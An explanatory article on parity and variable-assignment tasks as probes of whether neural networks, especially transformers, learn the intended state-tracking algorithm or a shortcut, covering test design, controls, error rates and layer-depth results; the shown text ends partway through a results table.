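# Parity and variable assignment as tests of whether neural networks learn the intended algorithm

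## The two tasks and the basic terms

Parity and variable assignment are two small problems that researchers use to study what neural networks learn. In parity, the task is to determine whether a string of bits (zeros and ones) contains an odd number of ones. In variable assignment, it is to determine the value of a variable after a short computer program has run. A few lines of code can solve either problem at any length, and a computer can quickly generate millions of examples with correct answers. Researchers can therefore train a network on these examples and compare what it learned with a procedure they know is correct. They can't make this comparison for most of what networks do, such as translating or summarizing text, because nobody can write down the correct procedure.

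### Parity

Take the string 1 0 1 1 0. The simplest way to find its parity is to go from left to right and keep track of whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). The count starts at even. The first bit is a one, so the running parity becomes 1. The zero leaves it at 1, the next one turns it to 0, the one after that turns it back to 1, and the last zero changes nothing. The running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the final entry is the answer: odd. In symbols, if x is the bit at step t and s is the running parity, then

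s(t) = (s(t−1) + x(t)) mod 2, with s(0) = 0.

At each step the procedure needs only the next bit and the current value of s. The value of s is the *state*, the information that has to be carried forward to process the rest of the input correctly. For parity the state is a single bit, however long the string, but changing any one input bit changes the answer. In a variant called sparse parity, the answer depends on only some of the positions, and the learner has to work out which ones from examples.

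### Variable assignment

Here is a program of the kind that variable-assignment experiments use:

a = True; b = not a; a = b; c = not a; print(c)

Running it by hand means going line by line and noting the current value of every variable.

| After the line | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = True | True | | |
| b = not a | True | False | |
| a = b | False | False | |
| c = not a | False | False | True |

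The program prints True. The third line overwrites a, so a reader who kept the first value of a would compute c as "not True" and answer False. The state is the whole row of the table, so it grows with the number of variables. Otherwise the procedure is the same as for parity, taking each item in turn and updating the state.

"Variable assignment" covers a family of tasks whose differences matter when comparing results. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, used two kinds of Python programs with true-or-false variables. Their "chain-like" programs have two or three variables and almost no redundant lines, since each operation builds on values that earlier lines have set. Their "diverse" programs have four to ten variables and a wider range of operations, including conditional ones (if b is true, set a to false). Wu, Geiger and Millière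 (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used programs without logical operations. Each program has 16 assignments, which set a letter either to a digit or to another letter, and a last line naming the letter whose value the model must give. The model must follow the right chain of letters back to a digit while ignoring "distractor" chains that lead elsewhere.

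*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such programs more systematically, by four kinds of update. A program may set a value once, overwrite a value with a new constant, change a variable based on its current value (x = x + 3), or exchange values between variables, as in a swap. The paper ranks the four in that order of difficulty. Parity belongs with the third kind, since a one in the string means "x = not x".

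### How the tasks are related

Any parity problem can therefore be rewritten as a variable assignment problem. The program starts with x = False, followed by "x = not x" for each 1 and "x = x" for each 0. For the string 1 0 1 1 0, x then takes the values True, True, False, True, True, which match the running parities above.

The translation also works in the other direction, as long as every assignment after the first either copies a value or negates it. Copying changes nothing and two negations cancel, so the final value equals the first value if the chain contains an even number of negations, and its opposite if the number is odd. In the worked program, the chain leading back from c is c = not a, a = b, b = not a, a = True. It contains two negations, so c equals the first value, True.

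Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, built a task out of such chains, with +1 and −1 in place of true and false. One of their examples reads a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; d = −f; c = +d; f = +e. The clauses are in scrambled order, so the solver must first find the chain, which runs a, b, e, f, d, c. The values along it are +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1. Zhang and colleagues point out that the parity of the minus signs determines the last value. A solver can therefore find that value by counting minus signs and skipping the variables in between, so a correct last value does not show that it followed the chain.

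The equivalence no longer holds once a program contains other operations. The line "x = x and False" sets x to False whatever its value was, so earlier negations of x stop mattering. Nothing in a parity problem can make earlier inputs irrelevant in this way. Overwriting also requires a network to tell a variable's current value from an outdated one, which LEGO avoids by assigning each variable only once. The two tasks overlap but differ, which is part of the reason for studying both.

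The two tasks share a general form. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) defines a *state-tracking problem* as one in which a text gives a sequence of updates to the state of the world and the solver must find the resulting state. Examples include tracking the pieces in a chess game and working out what code does.

### Neural networks, from the perceptron to the transformer

A neural network consists of many simple computing units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds the results and passes on an output. *Training* sets the weights. The network makes a prediction on an example, and the training software measures the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Nobody writes the network's procedure by hand, so researchers need experiments to find out which procedure the weights implement.

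Parity was hard for neural networks long before anyone trained a language model on it. The perceptron, a machine of the late 1950s, is in its simplest form a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Such a unit cannot compute the parity of even two bits, a function better known as exclusive or (XOR). To do so, a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ would have to output 0 for the input 0 0, so θ could not be negative. It would also have to output 1 for the inputs 1 0 and 0 1, so each weight would have to exceed θ. The sum of the weights would then exceed 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative, so the unit would output 1 for the input 1 1, where the correct output is 0.

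In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more generally that a machine that takes a weighted vote among units, each of which receives part of the input, cannot compute parity unless at least one unit receives every bit. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count Minsky and Papert's arguments among those that turned the field away from neural models and toward symbolic ones. The theorem does not rule out parity for modern networks, which can use the whole string, but parity has remained difficult for reasons that have more to do with how networks learn.

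Most of the experiments concern *transformers*, the networks behind most language models. A language model takes text split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, *attention* moves information between positions. The new list at each position includes a weighted sum of the lists at other positions, with weights computed from the content of the text. A small network then processes each position separately. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), transformers may have 12 to 96 layers or more, and in ordinary language models a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

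If attention puts equal weight on all five positions of 1 0 1 1 0, it returns their average, 3/5. This makes the proportion of ones easy to get, but the network must still work out whether the number of ones, three, is odd. In the worked program, attention at the final "c" can put nearly all its weight on the line that assigns c its value and fetch information from there.

A *forward pass* is one run of the network from the input to the next output token. The number of layers is fixed before training begins, so a 12-layer transformer has 12 rounds of attention in a forward pass whether the string has five bits or five thousand. If it has to answer in one forward pass, it can't use more rounds on a longer problem.

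A *recurrent network*, by contrast, takes in the tokens one at a time and updates a stored state after each, so the number of updates grows with the input. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) sketches a recurrent model for parity whose state is a single number. The state starts at 1, and each 1 in the input reverses its sign. On 1 0 1 1 0 the state goes to −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, and a negative final state means the number of 1s is odd. This is almost exactly the left-to-right procedure, so a tiny recurrent network can carry it out, though a network that starts from random weights still has to learn it.

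### Training, testing and prompting

Researchers train a network on one set of examples, the *training set*, and measure its accuracy on examples it has not seen, the *test set*. This guards against mistaking memorization for learning. A network could memorize the answers for all 32 strings of five bits, but there are about a trillion strings of 40 bits.

A test set is *in-distribution* if its examples come from the same random process as the training examples, with the same range of lengths, and *out-of-distribution* if they come from a different process. Anil and colleagues trained models on chain-like programs of 3 to 8 operations and tested them on programs of up to 19. The programs of 9 to 19 operations were out-of-distribution, although the rules of the language had not changed. Accuracy on inputs longer than any in training is *length generalization*. A person who understands how to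 run an eight-line program can also run a nineteen-line one, with more patience and some risk of slips, and the same is true of any network that has learned to update a state line by line.

Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting are two ways to get a language model to attempt a task. *Fine-tuning* takes a model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on examples of the task, which changes its weights. In *few-shot prompting*, the user puts a few solved examples into the input, followed by the new problem. This changes only the text that the model conditions on; as Jurafsky and Martin stress, the weights stay the same.

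With either method, the model can give the answer alone or show its working as well. A *scratchpad*, also called chain of thought, is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer. For parity, the natural scratchpad is the list of running parities. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) gives the example of the string 0 1 0 1, whose scratchpad is 0 1 1 0. The last digit of the scratchpad is the answer. For variable assignment, Anil and colleagues had the model copy out the program and add a comment after each line with the variable's new value. They also wrote parity in everyday English as a story about a coin that starts heads up. Williams flips it, Ward flips it, Valentine doesn't, and the scratchpad records which side is up after each person's turn. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the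 next forward pass, so a scratchpad lets a transformer store the state in text and use a forward pass for every token it writes.

### Where the pairing comes from

Anil and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, used parity and variable assignment together as tests of length generalization. They were concerned that long examples are rare in collections of mathematical proofs and worked solutions to mathematics problems, so a model must learn to handle long problems mostly from short ones. To test whether language models could do that, they chose these two tasks because they are simple enough for a researcher to examine how a model fails and "contrast the learned solutions with the ground truth algorithm".

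Anil and colleagues also needed a definition of length that would fit both tasks and others. They describe a problem as a starting state and a sequence of changes to apply to it, and define its length as the number of changes. Each new state depends only on the previous state and the change applied, which makes the sequence of states a deterministic Markov process. The solver receives the starting state and the changes and must give the final state. Anil and colleagues suggest that this framing extends to proving theorems and even to summarizing novels. The analogy is loose for novels, since nobody can list the states, but the framing fits the two chosen tasks exactly.

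The length of a parity problem can be measured in more than one way. The string 1 0 1 1 0 has length five if every bit counts as a step, and length three if only the ones count, because a zero leaves the state unchanged. Anil and colleagues ran experiments with both measures, varying the number of bits in one case and the number of ones in 30-bit strings in the other.

A program's length can also be measured in two ways, by its number of assignments or by its *dependency depth*, which is the length of its longest chain of dependent assignments. The worked example has four assignments, all on the chain that leads to c. Inserting "d = True; e = not d" before the print statement raises the number of assignments to six but leaves the dependency depth at four. A procedure that runs the program line by line then takes two extra steps, while one that works backwards from c along the chain takes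 none, so the two measures can help to tell such procedures apart.

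## How a test tells the intended algorithm from a substitute

For both tasks, the *intended algorithm* is the procedure that updates a state from left to right. A *shortcut* is any other procedure that gives right answers on the training inputs, and some shortcuts fail as soon as inputs fall outside the training range. The claim that a network "learned the algorithm" can mean that it gives right answers in the training range, gives right answers at every length, or goes through the same steps internally, and each meaning requires different evidence.

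### Three meanings of "it learned the algorithm"

An ordinary in-distribution test set can show only that a network gives right answers in the training range. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, in which the task is to accept strings made of a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. Among all strings of up to four bits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only those two strings is right on every string in that range but wrongly rejects 000111. Zhang and colleagues call in-distribution accuracy a potentially "deceptive metric" for this reason. Anil and colleagues saw the problem in practice when they trained the same model on the same parity data with different learning rates and batch sizes. The runs reached about the same in-distribution loss (the measure of error that training reduces) but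 had very different accuracy at other lengths.

No finite test can show that a network gives right answers at every length, but longer tests make this more credible. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trains networks on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tests them on sequences of up to 64,000. Some of the transformers stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length, so they would probably have passed a test that stopped at four times the training length.

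Correct outputs also don't show which steps produced them. A network that counted the ones exactly and then checked whether the total was odd would be right on every string without keeping a running parity. Conversely, a network could follow the intended steps and still fail on long strings because it makes occasional errors. To identify the steps, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read information, such as a variable's current value, from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Activation patching* tests whether the network uses it by replacing part of the internal activity with activity from another input and checking whether the output changes. Wu and colleagues did this with pairs of programs that differ only in the digit at the start of the queried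 chain. If copying the activity at one position from the first program's run into the second's changes the answer to the first program's digit, that activity helps carry the value to the output.

Probes can also help decide between procedures. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models texts in which objects are put into, taken out of and moved between seven boxes, then asked what one box contained. A model that updates its state from left to right should hold the contents of every box by the end of the text. A model that gathers information only when it reaches the question should hold the contents of the queried box only. In CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, probes for the queried box were right nearly 90% of the time on objects the text had mentioned (chance is about 50%), while probes for the location of every object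 stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). The model apparently gathered the information at the end. Such findings can also suggest new behavioral tests. Tang and colleagues found that the model suppresses a removed object everywhere, not just in the box it left, and used this to predict failures that existing tests had missed.

### Inputs on which procedures disagree

A behavioral test uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The experimenter lists the procedures the network might have learned, works out what each would output, and chooses inputs on which those outputs differ.

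| Task | Procedure | How it answers | Inputs that expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Running state | Updates the parity at every bit | None |
| Parity | Count, then look up | Counts the ones and recalls the answer that went with that count in training | Strings whose number of ones never occurred in training |
| Parity | Majority bit | Answers 1 if ones outnumber zeros, otherwise 0 | Strings such as 1 1 0 1 1, which has four ones |
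| Parity | Memorized strings | Recalls the answer for each training string | New strings, even of a familiar length |
| Variable assignment | Line-by-line execution | Updates the variables after every line | None |
| Variable assignment | Early constant | Gives the constant on the first line | Programs whose answer comes from a later line |
| Variable assignment | Ignoring overwrites | Uses the first value of each variable | Programs that overwrite a variable the answer depends on |
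| Variable assignment | Resolving the dependency graph | Links each use of a variable to the line that last set it and follows the links, several at a time | None if it can take enough rounds; otherwise, programs with a large dependency depth |

A single program can separate several of these procedures:

a = 3; b = 7; c = 5; b = c; d = b; print(d)

The correct answer is 5. A network that takes the first constant answers 3, and one that ignores overwrites answers 7, so a wrong answer is evidence of how the network got there. Executing the program line by line and resolving its dependency graph both give 5, and the two methods agree on every program when they run without error. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to check whether mistakes increase with the number of lines or with dependency depth.

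The pattern of errors also revealed a substitute when Anil and colleagues trained a model to compute parity on 30-bit strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested it on strings with 1 to 30. Outside the training range, accuracy swung between 0% and nearly 100% as the number of ones changed, because the model answered with whichever bit was clearly more common. That answer is 1 for strings with 25 or 26 ones, but it is correct only for 25. Average accuracy over these counts was no better than chance, so the average alone would have suggested random guessing.

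### Parity gives no partial credit

If the bits of a string are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, any rule that ignores even one bit gives the right parity exactly half the time.

To prove this, we pair each string with the one that differs from it only at the position the rule ignores. If that is the second position, 1 0 1 pairs with 1 1 1. One string in each pair has exactly one more 1 than the other, so their parities are opposite. The rule ignores the only bit that differs, so it gives both strings the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Every string belongs to exactly one pair and all strings are equally likely, so the accuracy is exactly 1/2.

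A rule that reads only 39 bits of a uniformly random 40-bit string predicts its parity no better than chance. If a network's true accuracy on such strings is above 50%, its answers must depend on every position, at least for some strings. Few tasks allow such a strong conclusion from accuracy alone.

The proof requires uniformly random bits. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, a rule that skips one bit and treats it as a 1 is right 90% of the time. The strings with 10 to 20 ones have a milder version of this problem. Anil and colleagues first chose the number of ones, with each number equally likely, and then shuffled the bits. Strings with 10 ones were therefore as common as strings with 15, although they are about five times rarer among all 30-bit strings. This makes the missing bit partly predictable from the other 29, so the best rule that ignores one bit is right about 61% of the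 time on the training distribution.

The proof also doesn't cover rules that read every bit but combine them wrongly. For example, guessing that the parity equals the more common bit is right for 22 of the 32 five-bit strings but only 2 of the 8 three-bit strings. A score from one short length can therefore be misleadingly high or low, so testing many lengths and reporting each separately is better.

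### Why programs leak clues

Variable assignment has no comparable guarantee. If b and c are independent and equally likely to be True or False, a is False three times out of four after the line "a = b and c". A network can therefore reach 75% accuracy on programs that end this way by predicting False from the last operator alone.

Other clues come from the *generator*, the software that writes the example programs. In the generator that Wu and colleagues used, the first line always assigns a digit because there is nothing to copy yet. Each later line has a 30% chance of assigning a digit and otherwise copies an existing variable. To favor long chains, the generator chooses which variable to copy, and later which to query, with probability proportional to the cube of the chain's length. Long chains tend to start near the top of a program, so the answer is often on one of the first two lines.

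To guard against some guesses, Wu and colleagues balanced the number of programs at each dependency depth from one to four. They also included distractor chains long enough that a network could not succeed by picking the value at the start of the longest chain. Neither measure removed the link between the answer and the early lines, and partway through training their network reached 56% accuracy largely by guessing constants from those lines. Balancing the programs by the line that contains the answer would have weakened that link.

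In LEGO, counting minus signs gives the last variable's value. A network can also identify that variable without following the chain because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it is the only one that appears just once.

Some cases in ordinary English tasks can also be solved without the intended algorithm. In the boxes task, which Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023, a model can give the contents of a box that no operation affects by copying the opening description. If three operations each affect one of seven boxes at random, the chance that a particular box is unaffected is (6/7)³, or 63%. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore separates these cases from those that require tracking a change. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) uses short stories about objects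 that move between locations. Its design makes it possible to check whether accuracy depends on how recently the story mentioned an object, and so to distinguish tracking from recall of the latest mention.

### Controls

An experimenter can't anticipate every clue but can estimate how much all the clues together contribute to accuracy. Anil and colleagues did this by training models on programs with randomly shuffled lines but the original answers. A model can't execute a program without knowing the order of its lines, so any accuracy above chance must come from clues that survive shuffling. On programs longer than those in training, these models did about as well as models trained on intact programs, so whatever the latter had learned about order didn't help them there.

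The result also depends on how length is measured. In uniformly random strings, the number of ones grows with the number of bits, from about 10 in a 20-bit string to about 20 in a 40-bit string. If accuracy falls on longer strings, the cause could be either the extra positions or the unfamiliar counts. Varying only the number of ones in strings of fixed length isolates the effect of the count. Anil and colleagues similarly compared the number of lines in a program with its dependency depth. The training programs had at most 15 operations, and on programs with 20, accuracy at each depth stayed roughly the same. This fits a network that resolves the dependency graph better than one that executes every line.

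Longer inputs also introduce difficulties unrelated to the algorithm. A network that has seen only 20 positions in training has not been trained on the 35th, and one that has learned when to write an end-of-sequence marker may stop its scratchpad too early. Anil and colleagues controlled for both by padding the strings and scratchpads with dummy tokens, which kept the total length constant and each scratchpad entry at the same distance from the bit it depended on. This helped, but the models still had significant trouble with longer strings, so these two difficulties could not fully explain the failure. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by always presenting chains of 12 variables but, in their length tests, training the network on the values of only the first six. The input length was therefore familiar at test time, and only the later steps in the chain were new.

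Comparisons between types of program also need matched programs. StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, derives all four of its difficulty levels from one source program. Suppose x is 4, y is 2 and the source program swaps them, so that x becomes 2. The version with self-referential updates gets the same result by adding a number (for example, x = x + 8, modulo 10), and the version with overwriting sets x = 2 directly. The easiest version reassigns x its initial value, 4. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same assignment positions, so these cannot explain a difference in accuracy between levels.

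StateBench pairs each sequence with one correct and four incorrect final states, so chance accuracy in its multiple-choice form is 20%. It presents every problem in six text formats because language models handle some formats much better than others, and a single format could make a model look worse at tracking state than it is. Other details of a test can have the same effect. In the boxes task, according to *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, smaller models often did not follow the required answer format or left out some boxes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* supplements open questions by comparing the probabilities a model gives to correct and incorrect continuations, which does not require the model to write an answer.

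### Planting a shortcut and measuring its use

A drop in accuracy on new inputs shows that a network has not learned a general procedure, but it doesn't show what the network does instead. Yang and colleagues addressed this by planting a shortcut in the training data and counting how often a network followed it. In their task, networks evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One network writes all its working in a single text, which it can read in full. Another, which they call a recursive model (unrelated to recurrent networks), is given only the subproblem it is solving.

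Each experiment uses a signal S that appears in the full working but that the recursive model cannot see. In training, S always equals the answer. The test set keeps the same type of expression but breaks the link. The *shortcut rate* is then

shortcut rate = (test examples on which the network answers S) / (all test examples).

In one case, the expression is add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long expression with value z. Squaring twice gives z⁴, and in training Y is z − z⁴ modulo 10, so the final answer is always z and a network can copy it from the earlier working. If z is 3, then z⁴ is 81, which is 1 modulo 10, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. For the test, Yang and colleagues chose new values of Y. If Y is now 6, the correct answer is 7, but a network that copies z still answers 3. The network that read all its working had been right on all 300 in-distribution examples. On the 300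 test examples, it was right 7.0% of the time and answered z 92.7% of the time, whereas random digits would match z only about 10% of the time. The recursive model was right on 87.3% of the test examples.

Across six such constructions, the network with the full working scored at least 99.7% in-distribution but only 0.3% to 14.7% on the test sets, with shortcut rates from 69.7% to 99.3%. The shortcut rate is most informative when there are many possible answers. In one construction, the answer is yes or no and S is always wrong in the test set, so the shortcut rate is 100% minus the accuracy. The network's accuracy of 9.7% in that construction, far below the 50% expected from guessing, is enough to show that it used the shortcut.

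The comparison works only if the recursive model can't recover S. The expression squares twice because the fourth powers of 1, 3, 7 and 9 all end in 1, so z cannot be inferred from the result. Yang and colleagues also excluded versions in which the visible part of the problem did not determine the correct answer, since the recursive model could then fail for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

The planted signal is perfectly reliable in training, and natural clues rarely are, so these rates are weak evidence of how often networks rely on less reliable clues. But the counting method works without a planted signal. An experimenter can test a network on many programs like the one that separates 3, 5 and 7, and record how often its answers match each procedure in the table. This method can detect only the procedures that someone thought to list.

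### Reading an accuracy figure

Even a network that follows the intended algorithm may make occasional mistakes. Suppose it gets each update wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The probability that it completes n steps without any error is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

For parity, the final answer can be right more often than this, because a second mistake reverses the effect of the first. Let p(n) be the probability that the running parity is right after n steps. It is right if it was right before and the network made no mistake, or if it was wrong before and the network made one:

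p(n) = (1 − e) p(n−1) + e (1 − p(n−1)).

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives p(n) − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p(n−1) − 1/2). The running parity starts out right, so p(0) = 1, and therefore

p(n) = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2.

With one mistake per thousand steps on average (e = 0.001), the two probabilities are as follows.

| Steps | No mistake at any step | Final parity right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
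| 100 | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 56.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 50.0% |

A network that gets 99.9% of its updates right has a final accuracy of about 57% after 1,000 steps, which is easy to mistake for guessing. With 300 test strings, the difference from 50% is a little more than two standard errors. Low accuracy on very long strings is therefore not enough to show that a network lacks the intended algorithm.

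The way accuracy falls as strings get longer is more informative. If the error rate per bit is constant, doubling the length squares 2p − 1, where p is the accuracy. A network that is right 90% of the time at 20 bits (2p − 1 = 0.8) should be right 82% of the time at 40 bits (0.8² = 0.64). If its accuracy drops to 50% instead, slips at a constant rate cannot explain the fall. When a network writes out its steps in a scratchpad, researchers can measure the errors directly. Anil and colleagues found a roughly constant error rate per step in a model they had fine-tuned with solved examples in its prompts. In models fine-tuned without such examples, the rate rose abruptly on strings longer than those in training.

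The parity formula does not apply directly to variable assignment. When a variable can hold any of ten digits, a second mistake is less likely to restore the correct value than in parity. If every update depends on the previous value, as in x = x + 3 (modulo 10), and each mistake produces a random wrong digit, final accuracy after 1,000 steps at e = 0.001 is about 40%, against a chance level of 10%. But a line such as x = 4 erases any earlier mistake in x, so a long program with many overwrites can be easier to get right than a short one in which every line depends on the one before.

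## What networks learn when they must answer in one step

If a 12-layer transformer updated the state once per layer, it could follow the intended algorithm for at most 12 bits in a single forward pass. Yet transformers reach almost perfect accuracy on much longer strings and programs when the test inputs resemble the training inputs, so they must be using a different method.

### Larger models failed at the same lengths

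In 2022, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of LaMDA, a family of Google language models, to answer without intermediate text. The versions had 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers trained them until accuracy on in-distribution examples stopped changing, which took 20,000 steps for parity and 18,000 for chain-like programs.

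The parity tests covered strings of 3 to 40 bits. The paper gives two ranges for the training strings, 10 to 21 bits in the main text and 3 to 20 bits in the appendix. Strings of 22 to 40 bits were new to the models in either case, but strings of 3 to 9 bits were new only if the main text is right. For variable assignment, the training programs had 3 to 8 operations and the test programs had up to 19.

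All four models were nearly perfect within the training range, but their accuracy dropped quickly beyond it. The largest model had about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest and failed in the same way. The training sets already contained a million bit strings and 1.5 million programs, and more data or computation did not help. Pretraining on ordinary text also seemed to matter little, since in early trials, models with random initial weights were often about as accurate as pretrained ones, both inside and outside the range.

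These models are old, and the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do. But they suggest that the networks were large enough to hold such a short procedure. The networks more likely failed because the training data did not distinguish the intended algorithm from other procedures, and training led to one of the others.

### Counting the ones

The experiment with 30-bit strings most clearly indicates what that other procedure was for parity. The model was right on 100% of new strings with 10 to 20 ones, the range used in training. Its accuracy swung between 0% and nearly 100% at other counts, which led Anil and colleagues to conclude that it counts the ones and then applies thresholds to the count.

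A transformer can compute parity over the training range in very few layers. Attention that puts equal weight on every position gives the proportion of ones, which determines the count if the string's length is known. The small network that processes each position must then determine whether the count is odd or even. It can start from an output of 0, add 1 if the count is at least 11, subtract 1 if it is at least 12, add 1 if it is at least 13, and so on up to 20. The output is then 0 for 10 ones, 1 for 11, 0 for 12, and correct for every count in the training range.

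If no training string has 23 or more ones, nothing in training would create a threshold at 23 or 24. Beyond the last threshold, the output stays the same however many ones are added. This constant output is correct for every other count, so accuracy alternates between 0% and 100% as the count increases. A network that kept a running parity would not show this pattern, because the 21st one would flip its state just as the 20th did.

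The pattern of errors fits counting well but does not show how the model computes the count. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) reached the same hypothesis from theory and tested it differently. They proved that a one-layer transformer can compute parity by summing the bits and then converting the sum to odd or even. In their construction, the second step is in effect a table with an entry for each possible sum, so a trained network might give wrong answers for sums that were rare in training.

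To test this, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. They then tested the models on strings of the same length, varying the frequency of ones from 5% to 95%. This change doesn't affect the intended algorithm, but the transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the frequency moved away from 50%. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, had perfect accuracy at every frequency. Only about one training string in 900 has ten ones or fewer, while at a frequency of 5% the average string has two. As the hypothesis predicts, when the researchers grouped test strings by their number of ones, accuracy was lower for counts further from 20, the average in training.

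The transformers did worse on unusually low counts than on unusually high ones, even though low counts are common early in every string and these models had to give the running parity at every position. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to associate count with position, since a count of three is ordinary at the sixth bit but very rare at the thirty-fifth. When they shifted the position numbers at random during training, which weakens that association, accuracy on low counts improved significantly.

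The same shifting also helped on longer strings, as did removing the position information, but neither made the transformers reliable there. Later experiments in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) found the same failure on parity and two other small state-tracking tasks, adding numbers modulo 5 and reordering three items. Beyond the training length, the transformers were exact on at most three strings in a thousand, while an LSTM stayed exact. "Exact" must mean more than getting a string's final parity right, since guessing would do that half the time.

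### Resolving a program in rounds

Counting works for parity because the order of the bits doesn't matter. The order of lines in a program usually does, but a network can still avoid executing them one at a time. Consider this program:

a = True; b = False; c = not a; d = not b; e = c and d; print(e)

The example has five assignments. A network could find a and b in one round, c and d in the next because c and d do not depend on each other, and e in a third. The number of rounds equals the dependency depth, which is three.

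Anil and colleagues found signs of this strategy in a 255-million-parameter model that they trained on diverse programs of up to 16 lines and tested on programs of up to 32. The model did best on programs with a small dependency depth, even when they had many lines. It also learned shallow programs before deeper ones. In the comparison of programs with 15 and 20 operations, too, extra lines did little harm if the depth stayed within the range seen in training.

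This also helps explain why networks had such trouble generalizing to longer chain-like programs. Longer chain-like programs tend to be deeper too, so the test programs exceed the training range in both length and depth.

### Combining updates in pairs

Following dependencies in rounds is no faster than working step by step on a single unbranched chain, because the chain's depth equals its number of steps. A network can still handle such a chain in fewer rounds by combining the updates before applying them.

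For parity, a 1 is the instruction "flip" and a 0 is the instruction "keep". Two flips make a keep, two keeps make a keep, and one of each makes a flip. Take the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1:

| Round | Combined instructions |
|---|---|
| Start | flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, flip, flip, flip |
| 1 | flip, keep, flip, keep |
| 2 | flip, flip |
| 3 | keep |

The combined instruction is "keep", so the parity stays at its starting value, even, which is correct because the string has six ones. Processing the eight bits in order takes eight updates, but pairing them takes only three rounds, because all the combinations within a round can happen at the same time. Combining n updates takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so 100 updates take 7 rounds and 1,000 take 10.

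The method also works when order matters. Suppose the updates are "double x", "add 1", "double x" and "add 3". The first two combine into 2x + 1 and the last two into 2x + 3. Applying the second result to the first gives 2(2x + 1) + 3 = 4x + 5. If x starts at 1, the answer is 9, the same as applying the updates one at a time to get 2, 3, 6 and 9. The pairs must stay in order, but a network can combine either pair first, and it can combine the last two updates before it has a value for x.

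Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can use this method for any task with a fixed, finite set of states, using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The width the network needs depends on the number of states, because representing a combined update in general requires storing where it sends each possible state. Parity has two states, but a program with ten true-or-false variables has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and one with ten variables that each hold a digit has ten billion. The general construction therefore needs little width for parity but is impractical for most programs. To combine the lines of a large program, a network would have to use the fact that each line changes only one or two variables.

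Some tasks need even fewer layers. Suppose that every line sets x to a constant or negates it:

x = True; x = not x; x = False; x = not x; x = not x; x = not x

A network can find the last line that assigns a constant, here False, and count the negations after it. There are three, so x ends up True. These two operations are enough for a program of any length.

Liu and colleagues showed that this example is typical of a large class. They proved that a transformer can handle many tasks with a number of layers that doesn't depend on the input length, though it can still grow with the number of states. Their proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem from the 1960s, which breaks finite-state systems into simpler components. Here, the components are counters that wrap around, such as one that alternates between odd and even, and memory cells that an input can overwrite.

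One exception is tracking five values as a program repeatedly swaps them between five variables. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot solve tasks like this for arbitrarily long inputs unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of computation that most researchers believe are different, are the same.

### Which of these solutions training finds

Such proofs show that suitable weights exist. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) stresses that they do not show that a network can learn those weights. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 tasks with inputs of length 100. They drew new random sequences throughout training, so memorization could not explain success. This table gives the best accuracy from 20 runs on four of the tasks, with the median in parentheses.

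| Task | 2 layers | 6 layers | 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 99.8% (83.0%) | 99.5% (85.2%) | 100% (90.4%) |
| Position and direction on a ring of four places | 98.0% (63.6%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Order of four items after rearrangements | 17.6% (15.1%) | 44.8% (31.1%) | 99.9% (91.0%) |
| Order of five items after rearrangements | 11.8% (11.0%) | 28.4% (24.3%) | 99.3% (91.2%) |

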